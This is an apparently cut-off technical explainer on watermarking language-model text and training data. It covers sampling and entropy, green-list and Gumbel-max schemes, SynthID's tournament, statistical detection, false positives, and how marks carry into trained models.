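# Watermarks in text and training data, and their effects on the models that learn from them

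## How language models choose words and where a mark can be hidden

A text watermark is a statistical pattern hidden in the word choices of a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Readers do not notice the pattern, but anyone who has a secret value called the key can test a text for it and calculate how often the same result would occur by chance. A dataset watermark is a mark that the owner of some documents puts into them before publishing, so that the owner can later show that a developer trained a model on them.

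The term "watermark" comes from papermaking. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (Fernandez, 2025), a doctoral thesis, traces it to thirteenth-century Italy, where the wire mesh of the papermaker's mould left marks in the sheet that showed against the light. Digital watermarks for images, sound and film followed in the 1990s, and watermarks for machine-written text came later. One of the earliest of these, from 2011, presumably helped Google Translate keep its own translations out of its future training data.

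Watermarks in text and watermarks in training data are more closely related now, because developers train language models on text from the web, and language models write a good deal of that text. A pattern that one company put into its chatbot's answers can end up in another company's training data. How the pattern affects a model trained on that data depends on how language models produce text.

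### Tokens, scores and a random draw

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. In English, a hundred tokens are about seventy-five words. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) gives 50,000 or more as a typical size. *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works*, a lecture by Raschka from August 2026, gives about 250,000 for current models.

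Text comes out one token at a time. The model takes the text so far (the user's prompt plus whatever the model has already written) and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. They can be any number, positive or negative, so a further step, the softmax, converts them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p(v)=\frac{e^{\ell(v)/T}}{\sum_{u} e^{\ell(u)/T}}$$

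Here $\ell(v)$ is the logit of token $v$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, which the operator sets. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If one token's logit exceeds another's by $d$, the first token is $e^{d/T}$ times as probable as the second. This ratio grows as the temperature falls, so a lower temperature favors the most probable token more strongly.

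The program then picks one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process until it picks a special end token or reaches a length limit. Operators can switch the randomness off and always take the most probable token (greedy decoding), or limit the choice to the $k$ most probable tokens (top-k) or to the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total, such as 0.95 (top-p). Most chatbots keep some randomness, which is why the same question asked twice often gets differently worded answers.

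The random choice can be repeated, though. A computer's random numbers normally come from a generator that starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. In one of Raschka's examples, a sentence about cold weather could continue with "overcast" or "gray". One fixed seed always produces "overcast", and another always produces "gray". Both versions read equally well, and nobody could tell from the sentence alone that a fixed seed was used.

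To embed a watermark, the program replaces the arbitrary seed with one computed from the key and the last few tokens of the text, which are called the watermark's context window. The seed then changes at every step, and only the key holder can reproduce it. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) compares this to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. Nothing changes for the players, but someone with a record of the moves could later check it against pi.

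*Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (Souverain, 2025) sorts watermarks by the stage at which they are inserted. In order, the stages are the training data, the training itself, the model's weights (the numbers that training has set), the probabilities for the next token, the draw that picks the token, and the finished text. In the finished text, a program can still swap synonyms or insert odd characters. Marks in the probabilities or the draw have the practical advantage of working with an existing model, without retraining.

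### Where there is a choice and where there is none

When a competent model reads the sentence "Berlin, the capital of Germany, was cold and grey", it puts nearly all the probability on "Germany" after "Berlin, the capital of", but several words are plausible after "cold and". Raschka gives made-up but reasonable figures for a position like this: 50 percent for "gray", 30 for "overcast", 15 for "gloomy" and 5 for "cloudy".

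Entropy puts a number on how much real choice there is:

$$H=-\sum_{v} p(v)\,\log_2 p(v)$$

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A certain outcome has an entropy of zero, and four equally likely tokens have an entropy of two bits. The entropy for Raschka's four weather words is 1.65 bits. If "Germany" has a probability of 0.999 and one other token has the rest, the entropy at that position is about 0.01 bits. Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would raise the probability of "gray" from 50 to 68 percent and cut the entropy at the weather position to 1.17 bits.

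A watermark cannot be hidden in a word choice where the entropy is close to zero. The model draws "Germany" whatever the seed, and a scheme that forced a different token would make the sentence false. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also point out that a human writer would have put "Germany" there too, so the word is no evidence of who wrote the sentence. No watermark design can remove this second difficulty.

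The room for a mark varies a lot from text to text. Anthropic's examples of places with little room are the word after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia…", the number after "2 + 2 =", and much of computer code. Proofreading also leaves little room, since nearly all the words in the result are the author's own. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, note that larger or more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next token, and that training on human feedback can narrow the choice further. If that tendency continues, better models will leave less room for a mark in each sentence.

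### Detection as a hypothesis test

The evidence for a watermark is a slight excess of agreement with the key over many tokens, because no single word is enough to reveal one. A statistical test shows whether the excess is too large to be plausibly due to chance.

The test starts from a null hypothesis: the text came about without the key. If that is true, each token agrees with the key only by coincidence, and the detector knows how often coincidence should happen. In the simplest case it is a coin flip. Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, give the example of a 100-token text with 65 agreements where luck would give about 50. The p-value is the probability of a score at least this high if no watermark were present. For $K$ agreements in $N$ tokens it is

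$$p=\Pr(X\ge K),\qquad X\sim\mathrm{Binomial}(N,\tfrac12),$$

which here comes to a little under 0.002. Keep the same 65 percent but make the text four times as long, with 260 agreements in 400 tokens, and the p-value drops to about one in a billion. This is why length matters so much and why a two-line message is nearly hopeless.

Whoever runs the detector sets a threshold and flags every text whose p-value falls below it. With a valid test, the threshold equals the false positive rate, the share of unmarked texts that the test flags. A false negative is a marked text that the test misses. For a given text length and strength of mark, lowering the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. How low the threshold should be depends on how many items the detector checks. Fernandez points out that at the scale of Facebook, with billions of images uploaded a day, a false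 positive rate of one in a thousand would mean millions of false alarms daily.

How far to trust a flag depends on how common marked text was to begin with, which the test does not measure. The p-value is therefore not the probability that the text is unmarked, though people often read it that way. Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays, of which 100 carry a watermark, with a detector that never misses a mark and has a false positive rate of 1 percent. It flags the 100 marked essays and about 99 of the others. Every flagged essay has a p-value below 0.01, but nearly half of the flags are wrong.

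The coin flips also have to be independent, but text often repeats phrases. If a phrase happens to agree with the key and occurs twenty times, a naive count includes the same coincidence twenty times. The usual remedy is to count each combination of token and context window only once. Because some phrases are common in all texts, Fernandez and colleagues also try many candidate keys on unmarked text and keep one whose p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, as the p-values of a sound test should when the text has no watermark.

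For most schemes, the key holder can detect the watermark without the model or the prompt. The seed at each position depends on the key and the few tokens before it, which are in the text. The detector splits the text into tokens, recomputes the seed at each position, and scores the token there, which takes little compute. Not needing the prompt matters in practice because, as Raschka says, someone checking a text found online usually doesn't know it. The exceptions are detectors that give more weight to high-entropy positions, or skip the others. They need the entropy at each position, so someone has to run a model over the text. *Invisible Entropy* (2025) describes a small model that can replace the original for this.

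### How models learn, and what forgetting would mean

Pretraining is the first stage of a language model's training. The developer feeds the model an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. The model learns which tokens tend to follow which, so it could also learn a pattern in token choices.

Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, selected dataset, such as questions with good answers. It turns a general text predictor into an assistant or a specialist. Each document has more influence than in pretraining because there are fewer of them.

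In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. This is a cheap way to pass on abilities. If the teacher's outputs carry a watermark, nearly all of the student's training text may be marked. Souverain describes developers who train on watermarked outputs to build a watermark into the student's weights.

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had not been in its training set. The data to remove is called the forget set, and the data whose influence should stay is called the retain set. Retraining from scratch without the forget set would achieve this, but it is usually too expensive for a large model, so practical methods adjust the existing weights to try to get a similar result. It is hard to check whether they have succeeded, since a model can stop repeating a text and still be influenced by it.

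### Who makes a mark, and why

Companies that run language models watermark the text their models write so that they, or others with access to a detector, can recognise it later. Kirchenbauer and colleagues were concerned about fake news, cheating on coursework and the need to keep synthetic text out of future training sets. There is now also a legal reason. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act requires providers to make generated text identifiable in a machine-readable way. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all turned to text watermarks. The detector tests a piece of text, and a false positive means that it has classified a person's own writing as machine-generated.

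Authors, publishers and makers of benchmarks (standard tests for models) worry instead that a developer will train on their documents without asking, or that test questions will leak into training and make the scores meaningless. Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, define dataset watermarking as designing a dataset so that training on it leaves a detectable signature in the resulting model. The mark need not be a pattern in token choices. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025), for example, proposes planting invented facts, which a model could hardly have learned elsewhere.

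The same statistics can be used to test whether a model was trained on marked text. In *Leave No TRACE* (2025), the null hypothesis is that nobody fine-tuned the model on the owner's marked dataset, and the evidence is text the model generates in answer to the owner's prompts. A false positive means accusing a developer who did nothing wrong. The owner is also in a weaker position than a provider, because the owner doesn't control the training and can often see only the model's answers.

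In practice the two kinds of mark overlap. A document's owner can have a language model rephrase it with a text watermark switched on, then publish the rephrased version. Fernandez and colleagues study this procedure, which uses a tool for identifying machine-written text to protect documents that people wrote. The overlap can also arise unintentionally when a developer trains a new model on a chatbot's watermarked answers. The new model may pick up a detectable trace of the mark, an effect that researchers call radioactivity. Such a trace would give the chatbot's provider evidence that its answers were used for training, even though the watermark wasn't designed for that purpose.

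Someone can make a mark by steering a model's word choices or by altering documents. Some of the pattern is lost when people edit the text or paraphrase it with another model. What remains may enter a training set and leave a trace in a new model's weights. If a rights holder or a court later demands that the developer remove the text from the model, the developer may try unlearning, but this may remove the knowledge of the text without removing the trace of the mark, or the reverse.

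## Green-list watermarks: favouring a secret part of the vocabulary

One way to mark a model's text is to pick a secret set of tokens at every step and make the model somewhat more likely to use them. Kirchenbauer and colleagues, who proposed this in January 2023, call the tokens in the secret set green and the others red. Researchers still compare new schemes against this one. Someone who writes without the key uses green tokens about as often as chance predicts, while the marked model uses more of them.

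### How the program picks a token

The operator fixes three numbers in advance: γ (gamma), the green share of the vocabulary, usually a half or a quarter; δ (delta), the amount that the program adds to the logits of green tokens; and $h$, the length of the context window, which was one token in the original experiments. For each new token, the program then does the following:

1. It runs the model on the text so far and gets a logit for every token in the vocabulary.
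2. It feeds the key and the last $h$ tokens into a hash function. This turns any input into a random-looking number, but always the same number for the same input.
3. With that number as the seed, it splits the vocabulary at random into a green list, which holds a share γ of the tokens, and a red list with the rest.
4. It adds δ to the logit of every green token and leaves the red ones alone.
5. It applies the softmax and draws a token as usual.

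In the earlier example of four weather words, "gray" has a probability of 50 percent, "overcast" 30, "gloomy" 15 and "cloudy" 5. Suppose δ is 2, the temperature is 1, and the split makes "overcast" and "gloomy" green. Adding 2 to a token's logit multiplies its weight by $e^2$, or about 7.39, and the softmax then rescales the weights to add up to one. "Overcast" rises to 57 percent and "gloomy" to 29, while "gray" falls to 13 and "cloudy" to 1. The model can still choose "gray", and after a different preceding word the split is different, so "gray" may be on the green list.

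If the program adds δ before dividing the logits by the temperature, the effective boost is δ divided by the temperature. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) uses this form in its audit of a commercial model. At a temperature of 0.5, a δ of 2 acts like a δ of 4, but the lower temperature also concentrates the probability on the top word, which works against the mark.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues start from a stricter rule, in which half the vocabulary is red and the program never picks a red token. Sixteen tokens are then enough for detection, since a person would avoid red tokens for that long by chance only once in 65,536 tries. But the rule damages predictable text. For example, "Obama" almost always follows "Barack", but half of all keys would forbid it. Under the softer rule, a token that is much more likely than the alternatives remains the most likely even when it is red.

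### The test

The detector rebuilds the green list at each position and counts how many tokens are on their lists. If $G$ of $T$ tokens are green, the score is

$$z=\frac{G-\gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

The numerator is the excess of green tokens over the number expected by chance. The denominator is the standard deviation of the green-token count in unmarked text, assuming each token is green with probability γ, independently of the others.

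Suppose a text has 200 tokens, γ is 0.5 and 130 tokens are green. The number expected by chance is 100, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{50}$, or about 7.07. The score is 30 / 7.07 = 4.24, and a normal curve gives a p-value of about 1.1 in 100,000. The exact binomial calculation gives 1.3 in 100,000, so the normal curve is a good approximation here. The approximation is less accurate for short texts and extreme scores.

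Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag a text when $z$ exceeds 4, which should happen to about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts. With γ at 0.5, a 200-token text needs at least 129 green tokens to be flagged. A much shorter text can also be flagged if the mark is strong. One of their examples, with γ at 0.25, has 28 green tokens out of 36, where chance would give 9. Its p-value is about 6 in 100 trillion.

δ does not appear in the formula. An operator can use a large boost for prose and a small one for code, or change the boost later, and the same detector still works.

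### How entropy limits the mark

Let $q$ be the total probability of the green tokens at some position before the boost. The boost multiplies their weight by $e^{\delta}$ and leaves the red tokens with their old weight of $1-q$. After rescaling, the probability of drawing a green token is

$$q'=\frac{q\,e^{\delta}}{q\,e^{\delta}+1-q}$$

With δ at 2, a $q$ of 0.5 rises to 0.88. If "Germany" has a probability of 0.99 and is red, $q$ rises only from 0.01 to 0.07, and the model still writes "Germany" 93 percent of the time. If "Germany" is green, $q$ rises only from 0.99 to 0.999. Averaged over these two cases, the probability of a green token rises from 50 percent to about 53 percent.

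These few points greatly change the length of text that a detector needs. If every position were an even split between green and red, the expected score would reach 4 after 28 tokens. If every position were like "Germany", it would take about 3,500. *Prevalence Bounds for Edited Watermarked Text* (2026) shows that if no token ever has more than 90 percent of the probability, the mark is weakest when just two tokens share all of it, 90 to 10. With γ at 0.5 and δ at 2, the expected green share is then 61 percent, and it takes about 340 tokens to reach a score of 4.

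Kirchenbauer and colleagues have a guarantee of this kind for whole texts. They use their own measure, spike entropy, because ordinary entropy doesn't fit the formula for $q'$ well:

$$S=\sum_k \frac{p_k}{1+m\,p_k},\qquad m=\frac{(1-\gamma)(e^{\delta}-1)}{1+(e^{\delta}-1)\gamma}$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of token $k$ before the boost. $S$ is close to 1 when many tokens share the probability and smallest when a single token has all of it. The expected number of green tokens is at least

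$$\frac{\gamma e^{\delta}}{1+(e^{\delta}-1)\gamma}\,S\,T,$$

where $S$ is now the average over the text. With γ at 0.5 and δ at 2, this comes to $0.88\,S\,T$. When the model has no choice at all, $S$ is 0.57 and the bound falls to exactly half the tokens, which is what chance gives anyway.

They tested the bound on about 500 continuations of news articles, each around 200 tokens long, written by OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta. The average spike entropy was 0.807, for which the bound gave a minimum of 142 green tokens, and the actual average was 159.5. At the threshold of 4, the detector caught 98.4 percent of the texts, including every text outside the quarter with the lowest entropy. The misses were mostly texts in which few next tokens were plausible. One of them reproduced a sports interview from the training data almost word for word and scored −1.1.

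### What a stronger mark costs

A larger δ makes the mark easier to detect, but it also produces more words that the model would otherwise have rated as unlikely. Researchers usually measure the damage by perplexity. They give the finished text to a second, larger model, note the probability $p(x_t)$ that it assigns to each token, and compute

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t)\right)$$

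A perplexity of 5 means that the judging model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity usually means more fluent text, but repetitive text also scores low. In two of the examples that Kirchenbauer and colleagues print, the marked version has a lower perplexity than the unmarked one (1.93 against 3.15, and 4.10 against 9.24). A watermark's effect on perplexity therefore has to be judged from averages over many texts.

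The 2023 measurements used models that are now very old. Ceppi and Sanchez (2026) repeated them in *Flip, Don't Shuffle* at the European Commission's research centre in Ispra, Italy. Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, continued 500 snippets of web text at a temperature of 1, and the larger Qwen3.5-27B judged the results. Unwatermarked text had a perplexity of about 5.4. The table gives the averages for the original scheme with a window of one token.

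| γ | δ | Average z | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 3.2 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 6.9 | 1.34 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 15.5 | 6.91 |
| 0.25 | 10 | 17.6 | 11.2 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 3.2 | 0.31 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 5.8 | 0.98 |
| 0.50 | 5 | 10.3 | 4.01 |
| 0.50 | 10 | 11.8 | 6.63 |

Setting δ to 1 raises the text's perplexity by only about 5 percent, but the average score stays below the usual threshold of 4. A δ of 2 gets most texts over the threshold and raises perplexity by 18 to 25 percent. From 5 upward, increasing δ improves the score too little to justify the added perplexity. With γ at 0.25, raising δ from 5 to 10 adds only two points to the score, because most tokens are already green at 5, while perplexity climbs from about 12 to nearly 17.

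A smaller green list (a lower γ) makes each green token stronger evidence, since chance produces fewer of them. If all $T$ tokens are green, the score is $\sqrt{T}$ with half the vocabulary green and $\sqrt{3T}$ with a quarter. But a smaller list also contains fewer good continuations, so the boost more often promotes a poor one. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that a γ of 0.1 was on the best trade-off curve in their experiments. In the newer table, at a δ of 2, a quarter gives higher scores than a half but also reduces text quality more, so the choice depends mostly on how short a text the operator wants to detect.

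Operators can also use beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations at once and then chooses the one with the highest overall score. This lets the program find sentences where green words fit naturally. With eight candidates, Kirchenbauer and colleagues produced strong watermarks with very little increase in perplexity. But tracking several candidates takes more computation, and a chatbot has to answer quickly.

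The distortion does not average out over keys, even though each word is green under some keys and red under others. *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues, 2023) states that it does, but a small example contradicts this. Suppose that one word has a probability of 90 percent and another has 10 percent, γ is 0.5 and δ is 2. If both words have the same color, nothing changes. If only the likely word is green, its probability rises to 98.5 percent. If only the unlikely word is green, the likely word's probability drops to 55 percent. The average over the four possible colorings is 83 percent instead of 90. The likely word can gain at most 10 percentage points but can lose many more, so averaged over keys, the scheme shifts probability toward less likely words.

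Zhao, Ananth and colleagues (2023) prove in *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* that the boost never changes any token's probability by more than a factor of $e^{\delta}$ in either direction, and that it moves at most δ/4 of the total probability from one set of tokens to another. This guarantee is weak when δ is 2, because it still allows a token's probability to change by a factor of 7.4 and half of the total probability to move.

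Perplexity can also reveal damage that other tests miss. Hwang, Nasery and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers*, looked at a model trained to imitate a green-list watermark with a δ of 4 whenever it wrote French. Its accuracy on French tests fell only from 0.64 to 0.61, but its perplexity on French creative writing rose from 4.63 to 28.27, and its rating from a judging model fell by half. Some of this damage may come from the training rather than the boost, so a chatbot that adds the watermark as it writes may not be damaged to the same extent. But the results show that multiple-choice accuracy is a poor test of what a watermark does to prose. Hwang and colleagues reduce the damage by boosting only those green tokens whose logits are close to the top one. The watermark then appears in fewer places, which works for them because they can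 collect evidence over many answers, but not for someone who has to judge a single short text.

### How many preceding words to use

With a window of one token, the green list after "the" is always the same. Anyone with enough of the model's output can count which words follow "the" unusually often and work out part of the list without the key. Longer windows make this much harder, because every combination of preceding words has its own list. Kirchenbauer and colleagues estimate that a brute-force attack has to send $|V|^{1+h}$ tokens to the detector, where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary and $h$ is the length of the window. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that is 2.5 billion tokens with a window of one and 125 trillion with a window of two.

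Short windows can also hurt the text. In *Three Bricks*, Fernandez and colleagues saw more repetition with short windows, since a loop of words that happens to be green gets the same boost each time it repeats. Long windows make the mark less robust to editing, because changing one word also changes the green lists for the next $h$ positions. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend a window of two or three tokens for the simple version of the scheme.

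They also describe a more elaborate rule, in which a token's color depends on the token itself and on just one of the preceding $h$ tokens, which the key selects. This keeps a wide window without the heavy loss under editing. But the program must compute a separate list for each candidate token, and the original method shuffles the entire vocabulary every time. Ceppi and Sanchez instead make each token green independently with probability γ. The green list then varies slightly in size, but the test stays the same, because an unmarked token is still green with probability γ. Their version of the elaborate rule runs more than 6,000 times faster than the original, and in their tests the watermark added less than 1 percent to generation time.

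### Why repeated phrases count only once

Suppose that an unmarked text of 200 tokens contains a badly formatted table, in which the same pair of adjacent tokens appears sixty times. With a window of one and γ at 0.5, there is an even chance that the key makes the second token in the pair green all sixty times. If the other 140 tokens split evenly, the text has 130 green tokens and a score of 4.24, the same as in the worked example above. But a single random choice determined the colour of all sixty tokens. Counting them as one token gives 71 green tokens out of 141 and a score of 0.08.

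This happens in real text. In *Three Bricks*, Fernandez and colleagues found an unwatermarked encyclopedia article about a genus of insects that contained a long run of line breaks and had a p-value of $10^{-21}$. Earlier papers had missed the problem because they checked false positives on only about 500 texts, far too few to measure a rate of 1 in 100,000. Fernandez and colleagues tested 100,000 Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens, each with ten keys. The z-test flagged far more than it should have, and the error was worst for short windows.

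They fix it by replacing the normal curve with the exact binomial formula and counting repeats only once. After that, the false positive rates matched the theory for every window of one token or more. The detector could instead skip every position whose window it has seen before, whatever token follows, but it would then lose more evidence. If someone pools many answers from the same model, as Hwang and colleagues do, the detector has to ignore repeats across all the answers, since similar questions produce similar phrases.

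Counting once still leaves a smaller bias from phrases that are common in all texts. In their later study of rephrasing, Fernandez and colleagues give the example of a key that makes 50.5 percent of the tokens in ordinary text green, instead of 50. This adds a harmless 0.14 to the score of a 200-token text, but it adds 3.2 for a document of 100,000 tokens, so an unmarked book could come close to the threshold. They therefore screen their keys on unmarked text first.

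### One green list for everything

If the window has length zero, the green list depends only on the key, so the program boosts the same tokens at every step. The detector uses the same formula for $z$. Zhao and colleagues, who call this version Unigram-Watermark, prove that it withstands about twice as many edits as the version with a window of one. It is more robust because changing a word affects only that word's colour and not the lists that come after it.

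The drawback for the test is that common words now repeat on a large scale. If "the" is green, it is green every time. Under a random key, the standard deviation of an unmarked text's score is no longer 1 but roughly

$$\sqrt{V},\qquad V=\frac{1}{T}\sum_i c_i^2,$$

where $c_i$ is the number of times that token $i$ occurs. Take a text of 200 tokens in which ten common tokens occur eight times each and the other 120 occur once. $V$ is 3.8, and the standard deviation is 1.95. A score of 4, which should come up about 3 times in 100,000, then comes up for about one key in fifty. And because most English texts share the same common words, an unlucky key produces false positives again and again. Zhao and colleagues bound the false positive rate with this same quantity $V$, and in practice they use a threshold of 6 instead of 4.

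With a fixed list, the detector can also count each distinct word only once, but this leaves fewer tokens to score. In the *Three Bricks* experiments, it left about 100 tokens per text, compared with 150 when the window was one token or longer. With δ at 2 and a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, the detector found 16 percent of the marked texts with the fixed list and 41 percent with a window of one. Even with this correction, the fixed list produced slightly more false positives than the theory predicts.

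A fixed list is also the easiest to steal, since an attacker only has to find out which words the model overuses overall. Zhao and colleagues accept this, but argue that a useful attack is difficult without access to the unmarked model and that the operator can replace the list from time to time.

The evidence on text quality is mixed. Zhao and colleagues had crowd workers rate 100 marked and 100 unmarked texts from LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the averages were 3.67 and 3.66. In their later study, though, Fernandez and colleagues found that the fixed list often produced degenerate text, and they left it out of their experiments. The strength of the boost may explain part of the disagreement. The raters saw texts with a δ of 2, and at that strength *Three Bricks* found little difference between window lengths. Marked answers had an average similarity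 to unmarked ones of 0.61 with a fixed list and 0.62 with a window of four, where 1 means identical in meaning. With a δ of 4, the scores fell to 0.50 and 0.57.

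## Watermarks that replace the random choice of words

A program can also leave the model's probabilities unchanged and use the key to make the random choice of each word. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, worked out a scheme of this kind in autumn 2022, while on leave at OpenAI, and outlined it that November in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. He never published a paper about it. In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking* (2026), he writes that by the time he sat down to write one, the field had already absorbed the idea and moved on. The formulas below come from researchers who wrote the scheme up later.

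### Aaronson's rule

At each position, a keyed hash function takes the context window and a candidate token $v$ and returns a number $r_v$ between 0 and 1. To anyone without the key, these numbers look random and evenly spread. If the model gives token $v$ the probability $p_v$, the program picks the token with the largest value of

$$r_v^{1/p_v}.$$

The exponent handicaps unlikely tokens. A token with a probability of 5 percent has its number raised to the 20th power, so it wins only if that number is very close to 1. Here is one possible outcome for the four weather words:

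| Token | $p$ | $r$ | $r^{1/p}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| gray | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| overcast | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| gloomy | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| cloudy | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.12 |

The program writes "overcast". "Cloudy" has the highest keyed number, but not by enough to make up for its low probability.

Over random keys, each token wins exactly as often as the model's probabilities require. The value $r_v^{1/p_v}$ is at most $x$ when $r_v$ is at most $x^{p_v}$, which happens with probability $x^{p_v}$. The density of token $v$'s value at $x$ is the derivative of this, $p_v x^{p_v-1}$. For $v$ to win with the value $x$, all the other tokens must have values below $x$. The probability of this is the product of their $x^{p_u}$, which is $x^{1-p_v}$, because the other probabilities add up to $1-p_v$. Therefore

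$$\Pr(v\text{ wins})=\int_0^1 p_v\,x^{p_v-1}\,x^{1-p_v}\,dx=\int_0^1 p_v\,dx=p_v.$$

In *Three Bricks*, Fernandez and colleagues prove the same result with exponential random variables. Many papers call the rule Gumbel-max sampling because taking logarithms twice turns it into an older method that adds random numbers from the Gumbel distribution to the log-probabilities.

### The score and how fast it grows

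The detector recomputes the keyed number $r_t$ of each token in the text and adds up

$$S=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln(1-r_t).$$

In unmarked text, each $r_t$ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Each term then has a mean and standard deviation of 1, and the sum follows a gamma distribution with mean $T$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{T}$. An unmarked text of 200 tokens scores about 200, give or take 14.

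Now suppose that the model hesitates between two equally likely tokens at every position. The exponents are equal, so the program takes the token with the larger number, and the average score per token becomes

$$\int_0^1 2r\,\bigl(-\ln(1-r)\bigr)\,dr=1.5.$$

Two hundred such tokens score about 300, which is seven standard deviations above the 200 expected from unwatermarked text. The exact p-value from the gamma distribution is about 3 in 10 billion. A normal approximation would give less than one in a trillion, overstating the evidence by a factor of more than 400, so Fernandez and colleagues use the exact formula.

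A chosen token of probability $p$ scores on average the harmonic number of $1/p$, which is $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1n$ when $1/p$ is a whole number $n$. The average is 2.08 for four equally likely tokens and 1.89 for the weather words. A token with a probability of 1 scores 1 on average, the same as in unmarked text.

If every position is a 90-to-10 choice between two tokens, the average score is about 1.26, and a text needs about 250 tokens to score four standard deviations above chance. The green list with γ at 0.5 and δ at 2 needs about 340 tokens for the same choices, even though it distorts the probabilities. Aaronson reported that a few hundred tokens were enough for a reasonable signal in a prototype that Hendrik Kirchner built at OpenAI.

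This mark has no boost to turn up, so the operator can strengthen it only by raising the temperature, which gives the model more real choice. In the *Three Bricks* experiments, with a window of four tokens and a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, the detector found 43 percent of the marked texts at a temperature of 0.8, 71 percent at 1.0 and 80 percent at 1.1. With a green list at a temperature of 0.8, it found 44 percent when the boost δ was 2 and 88 percent when δ was 4, but the answers at the higher setting differed more from the unmarked ones.

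### The same prompt always gets the same answer

Aaronson's rule is deterministic once the operator has fixed the key, so a user who asks the same question twice gets the same text. Loops can occur, as they do with green lists, because a repeated context window produces the same keyed numbers and probably the same token.

*TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a scheme from Meta, restores variety by adding a second key. At each step, the program uses the second key with probability $\alpha$ and the first key otherwise. The detector has no record of which key produced which token, so it computes a score for each key and averages them, with weight $1-\alpha$ on the first and $\alpha$ on the second. Each score is pure noise at tokens chosen with the other key, so detection requires about $1/(\alpha^2+(1-\alpha)^2)$ times as much text. Using the second key a tenth of the time requires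 about 22 percent more text. Using each key half the time doubles the required length, but gives the program up to two possible tokens at every step.

### The tournament in SynthID-Text

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text keeps some ordinary randomness in a different way. Dathathri and colleagues pick each token with a knockout tournament:

1. The key and the last four tokens give a seed.
2. From the seed, $m$ separate functions each assign a score of 0 or 1 to every token in the vocabulary. The scores look like fair coin flips.
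3. The program draws $2^m$ candidates from the model's probabilities. The same token can appear several times.
4. It pairs the candidates at random. In each pair, the one with the higher score under the first function advances, and ties go to either at random.
5. The winners meet in new pairs under the second function, and so on until one token is left.

Take a tournament with one layer and two equally likely tokens, A and B. A quarter of the time both have a score of 1, so the winner's score is 1. Another quarter of the time both have a score of 0, and so does the winner. In the remaining half, one token has a 1 and the other a 0. The program draws two candidates, and the token with the 0 can win only if both draws produce it, which happens a quarter of the time. The winner's average score is therefore

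$$\tfrac14\cdot 1+\tfrac14\cdot 0+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac34=0.625,$$

compared with 0.5 in unmarked text.

For any set of probabilities, the average score after one layer is $\tfrac12+\tfrac14(1-C)$, where $C=\sum_v p_v^2$ is the probability that two draws give the same token. A match between two copies of the same token produces no evidence, but a match between different tokens raises the average score to 0.75, because the winner scores 0 only when both tokens do.

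Dathathri and colleagues mostly use 30 layers, which would take more than a billion candidates for every token of text. Fortunately, the program can calculate the winner's probabilities without drawing any of them. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks*, write one layer as

$$p^{(\ell)}(v)=\bigl(1+g_\ell(v)-q_\ell\bigr)\,p^{(\ell-1)}(v),$$

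where $g_\ell(v)$ is the token's score in layer $\ell$ and $q_\ell$ is the total probability, before that layer, of all the tokens that score 1. The program applies this formula once per layer and then makes one ordinary random draw from the result. On Gemma 7B, a small open model from Google, 30 layers lengthened the time per token by 0.57 percent, from 15.527 to 15.615 milliseconds. Aaronson's rule added 0.26 percent.

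### How many layers help, and how detectors weigh them

Each layer leaves less choice for the next. In the example with A and B, the first layer turns the even split into 75 to 25 for half of all seeds. Two candidates in the second layer are then more likely to be the same token, which lowers the average score to 0.609 in that layer and 0.597 in the third.

Adding layers still helps at first. In 200 tokens of this kind, the average score is 3.5 standard deviations above chance with one layer and 5.4 with three. But every layer adds the same amount of noise, however little evidence it contributes, so in a plain average over 30 layers, the weak late layers dilute the evidence from the early ones.

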